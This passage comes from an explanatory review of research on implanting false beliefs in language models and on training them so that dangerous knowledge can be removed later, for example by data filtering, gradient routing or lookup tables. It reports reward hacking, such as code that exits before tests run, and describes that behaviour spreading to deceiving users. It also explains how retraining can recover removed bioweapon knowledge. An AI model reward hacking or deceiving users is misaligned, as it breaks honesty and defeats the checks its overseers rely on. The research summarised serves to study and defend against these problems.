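Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, applied similar tests to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They also trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, that model acted on new ones in 86% of its answers to simple questions, without citing the prompt as its source, compared with 9% for the original model. But when users said that authoritative sources disagreed, the separately trained copies held on to their claims more often than the single model did.

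The researchers also decoded the models' activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were rare when a copy stated its own implanted claim but more common with other false claims, so the training had not stopped it from recognising falsehoods in general.

As a side effect, however, the separately trained copies became much worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. The single model kept most of this ability. The copies' scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

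The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. The tests involved *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a training program scores answers, for example by writing code that exits before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, for instance by deceiving users. Describing the hacking as acceptable in a prompt during training can prevent this spread.

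Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It defended the belief in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did.

When the researchers then trained the model to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Yet documents that linked reward hacking to something new did shape later learning. A model that had read that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to hack.

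Jose and Stastny conclude that this training can add a new association but, at the scale they tested, can't override an established one, even when the model appears to hold the new belief. They used one model and one set of coding problems. They also suspect their documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and bad behaviour. The belief was a judgement about what is acceptable, which may be harder to implant than a fact about baking.

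### Is the true belief still there?

A model can adopt a false belief without losing the information behind the true one. When Qwen3-32B reasoned about the cake claim, it sometimes stated that 350°F is the common advice and then answered 450°F anyway.

This matters for anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge by replacing it with plausible falsehoods, a use that Sutradhar and Roger mention. The tests of belief depth measure how firmly a model holds the false claim, not whether someone could recover the true one. When Deeb and Roger tried to remove facts that models had learned in pretraining by training them on wrong answers, a relearning test recovered most of the facts. Training on varied documents might overwrite more, but showing this would require the same kind of test.

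## Can a model be trained so that knowledge can be taken out later?

In ordinary training every example can change every weight, so knowledge of different subjects ends up mixed together. Developers can avoid some of this by changing how they train the model. There are four main approaches:

| Approach | What changes in training | How to take knowledge out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The model never sees the unwanted text | Nothing to take out | A new training run for each version of the model |
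| Gradient routing | The unwanted text mainly changes a reserved group of weights | Set those weights to zero | Somewhat worse performance on everything else |
| Table inside the model | Short word sequences get entries in a large table | Clear entries, but an entry is not a fact | Weights that other parts of the model could have used |
| External database | The model learns to look facts up | Delete them from the database | Marking up all the training text, and extra steps for each lookup |

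### Leaving the text out

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the text and others on a version without documents related to biological weapons. A program first searched each document for listed terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed this step. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version dropped every flagged document.

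The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on biology questions when they couldn't see the answer options side by side. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles gives even better evidence that the knowledge was absent. It quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations much as RMU does, but it didn't improve the filtered models' answers about biological weapons. Those models had no hidden knowledge to bring back, so an attacker would have to teach them the subject using suitable text, which can be expensive. The dataset used for that kind of retraining, together with related datasets and tests, cost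 over $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. The filtered models had not learned the facts in training, but they could still find an answer in a text. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract.

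The team also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data, but found no clear benefit over filtering alone. They suspect the documents, which a language model had rewritten one at a time, didn't describe a coherent false world. Slocum and colleagues had found that consistency matters when implanting a false belief.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the biology filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that the advantage grows with model size. But its classifier flags tokens related to a dangerous subject, which are not necessarily the ones that teach a dangerous ability. The study also warns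 that a sufficiently capable model might learn the ability from the few examples the filter misses.

### Giving unwanted knowledge its own weights

*Gradient routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the unwanted text in training but controls which weights it changes. It sets parts of an example's gradient (the changes the example would make to the weights) to zero.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking*, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer for the unwanted subject and handles three kinds of example differently:

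| Example | How the network processes it | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normally | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as safe | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Normally | All weights |

The labelled safe examples teach the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developers set those weights to zero permanently.

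#### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

When a model trains on unlabelled text about the unwanted subject, most of what it learns about that subject goes into the reserved weights, although the ordinary weights could learn it too. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. They suggest that labelled examples first build features in the reserved weights, and that these features are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they improve the predictions. This leaves less error to correct, so the other weights learn less of the same information.

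Cloud and colleagues saw a related effect when they routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. This came to 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. So the leakage was

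965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of it as usual. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

#### Comparison with filtering

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any level of performance on other subjects, the model trained with masking was worse at predicting biology than a model trained with either filter. One reason is that articles on other subjects contain some biology. The weak filter leaves it in, and the strict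 filter removes it along with everything else in those articles.

They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking. The masked model may have relearned biology slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. Its advantage over a weakly filtered model that started out equally good on other text disappeared later in the retraining.

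With masking, the model learned general knowledge only as well as a model trained with 5% to 6% less compute. In earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues, performance on other text got worse as they routed more text. When every unwanted example was labeled, filtering also made the removed knowledge harder to restore by retraining than routing did. Routing was better only when some labels were missing, as they usually are in web text.

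Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to each feed-forward layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text about one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared weights only half the time. After training, a developer can switch any combination of modules on or off. This takes one training run, whereas filtering would need five to produce a general model and a version with each subject.

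With complete labels, a model with a module switched off performed much like a filtered model. With half the labels missing, the model with a module switched off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, so filtering had kept out much less. Both methods became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject.

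Their retraining test was mild, using only about half a million tokens. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

### A table inside the model

A developer could also build a literal lookup table into a language model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues did this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), to improve performance rather than to delete anything. Their table, Engram, stores information about sequences of two or three tokens.

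An ordinary model has to assemble the meaning of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" over several layers. In an example cited in the Engram paper, the activations at "Wales" represent a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and identify Diana only at layer 6. Engram lets the model look up "Princess of Wales" in an early layer.

There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row, so Engram uses hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number. Because different sequences can get the same number, Engram uses eight functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins the rows it finds into one list of numbers, *e*.

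The same words can mean different things, and a row may contain information about an unrelated sequence. Engram therefore has a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the retrieved information enters the model. Leaving out some scaling and smoothing steps, the calculation is

gate = σ(*h* · *Ke* / √*d*)

new activations = *h* + gate × *Ve*

Here *h* is the model's current activations, *d* is how many numbers they contain, and *K* and *V* are matrices learned in training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate opens when the retrieved information matches the context and otherwise stays nearly closed. In the team's displayed examples, it opened most at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

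#### How much should the table hold?

Cheng and colleagues worked with *mixture-of-experts* models, whose feed-forward layers contain many separate parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The weights a token doesn't use are spare capacity, because adding more of them makes the model larger without increasing the computation per token. The team kept the total size fixed and varied how much of this capacity went to the table instead of experts. The models did best with about 20–25% of this capacity in the table, which lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 in the larger of two settings. Models with too large a table did worse, because stored patterns can't replace computation that depends on context.

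The team then trained two models on the same text, each with 26.7 billion weights. One had 72 experts in each layer, while the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about lesser-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Difficult school science (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
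| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Reasoning scores rose more than scores on the two tests of plain recall. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table takes over recognising familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for other tasks. As evidence, they found that activations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. But the benefit may depend on size and design. *Memory Grafting* (2026) tested plain Engram in a model with 2.8 billion trainable weights and reported an average score of 52.43 on nine tests, compared with 51.95 without it.

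#### Switching the table off

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the trained model, the model kept 29–44% of its original scores on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues had a similar but milder effect.

The test doesn't quite support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the table is the main store of the model's facts. If the model can no longer recognise a person's name, it will fail to recall facts about them, even if those facts are in other weights. The small gain on trivia questions also suggests that the table mostly does what the rest of the network would otherwise have done. The team also acknowledges that the model was never trained without its table, which could lower its scores for other reasons.

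Clearing an entry would not delete a fact, whatever the table holds. The entry for "Princess of Wales" affects every sentence that contains the phrase, whether it is about Diana, her marriage or a pub named after her. The model could still retrieve the fact that she married Prince Charles through "Lady Diana Spencer". Hashing makes deletion even less precise. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TF-Engram* that unrelated phrases share rows, so clearing the rows for one phrase would damage others. Their version avoids this by giving each phrase a separate entry, but the entries still stand for phrases, not facts.

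### Facts in an external database

A database outside the model can have one entry per fact. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, had a language model mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The resulting database contained 54.6 million entries, each linking a subject and a relation to a value. For example, one entry links "Napoleon" and "date of birth" to "August 15th, 1769".

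The researchers inserted a database lookup and the value it returned before each fact in the training text. Training ignored the model's errors in predicting the returned values, so the model got no direct reward for memorising them. It still learned when to make a lookup, what to search for and how to continue the sentence. When the trained model writes a lookup, a separate program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

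These results are for models with 382 million weights. The first test measures how many of the statements in a generated biography are true. In the second, the model completes short factual statements.

| Model | True statements in biographies | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With the database on, the small model scored close to Llama 2 7B's 34.0% on biographies, although Llama 2 has about 18 times as many weights. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, deleting database entries made the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on the authors in those entries, and its performance on other tests did not drop.

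The network still absorbed a good deal, as the last row shows. It could complete 38.5% of the statements without the database, partly because some answers are guessable. One test item asks for the word after "Indian" in a statement about Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, and the expected answer is "actor". A model can learn that Wikipedia often continues this way without storing anything about Sahni. It can also learn a fact from an unmarked sentence, even if training ignores its errors on the same fact when it appears as a returned value.

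#### An audit of deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked where answers came from after deletion. They removed a fact and all its listed variants from the database, then asked about it with lookups on and with lookups off. In 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer with lookups off only 0.11% of the time.

With lookups on, the model gave the deleted answer more often, in 0.7% of tests on the original database and 13.6% on databases the researchers had filled with related entries. For example, after they deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the database might still list it as the seat of government of "Government of United States". Before deletion, the model had answered about 33% of questions correctly on the filled databases, so it kept roughly two fifths of its original score. It could recover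 deleted facts from related entries, much as a deleted belief can be inferred again from other beliefs.

The 0.11% figure is good evidence that the model doesn't readily produce deleted facts from its weights, but weaker evidence that the weights contain nothing about them. The model had learned to rely on lookups, so it may answer badly without them even when its weights hold some of the information. Raeesi and Roed kept the weights fixed, so their audit doesn't show whether retraining would bring the facts back.

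The method also has practical drawbacks. Lookups add tokens to every text, matching errors can return the wrong value, and the format suits only facts with a clear subject, relation and value. Zhao and colleagues tested only small models and note that longer or less structured knowledge is hard to put into the database.

### What has to be decided before training

Filtering and gradient routing both require developers to name the unwanted subject before training starts. Absorption allows the labels to be incomplete, but developers still need some examples. If a company discovers after training that its model contains dangerous knowledge about a subject nobody labelled, it has to retrain the model or use unlearning methods, which are less reliable.

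Developers need less foresight with a database, because they have to decide which kinds of fact to store there but not which ones they will later delete. This suits requests to remove personal information, which arrive one at a time and concern arbitrary facts. Gradient routing might also work for single facts. Roland and colleagues describe a parallel method by Ghosal and colleagues that reserves small sets of weights for many individual facts, although so far it has done this at only one model size.

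Choosing a subject to remove doesn't determine which knowledge belongs to it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models may combine harmless pieces of information for harmful purposes, and that removing those pieces could damage beneficial uses. Much of the biology needed to make a bioweapon, for example, is also needed to make a vaccine. Roland and colleagues accept that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

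Skills are usually harder to separate than facts because so many kinds of text teach them. Reserving some weights for arithmetic would not keep it out of the ordinary weights if the remaining text still contained prices, dates and recipes. The reserved weights are switched off while the network processes that text, so the ordinary weights would learn to add. Even in Roland and colleagues' small experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. Most of what a model needs to predict such a story can be learned from the other stories.

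Some skills are easy to separate from the rest of what a model learns. Selective gradient masking removed most of a model's Spanish, even though a language is more than a list of facts. This worked because English stories teach very little Spanish. How easily a skill can be removed probably depends mostly on whether the remaining text gives practice in it.

General tendencies seem to be the hardest case. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on such knowledge.

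Gradient routing may do better here, because it can separate behaviours as well as texts. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to walk to two kinds of square on a small grid, and sent what it learned about each kind to a different part of the network. They then kept only the part that led to the desired squares. With labels for 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. The task was very simple, though, and deleting part of a network won't always leave a program that behaves sensibly.

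*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that learn by trial and error. When a detector spots unwanted behaviour, the training program blocks the change to the weights that will be kept and doubles the change to a removable set. Absorption may also pull cases that the detector misses into the removable set, but unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to look for would be learned as usual.
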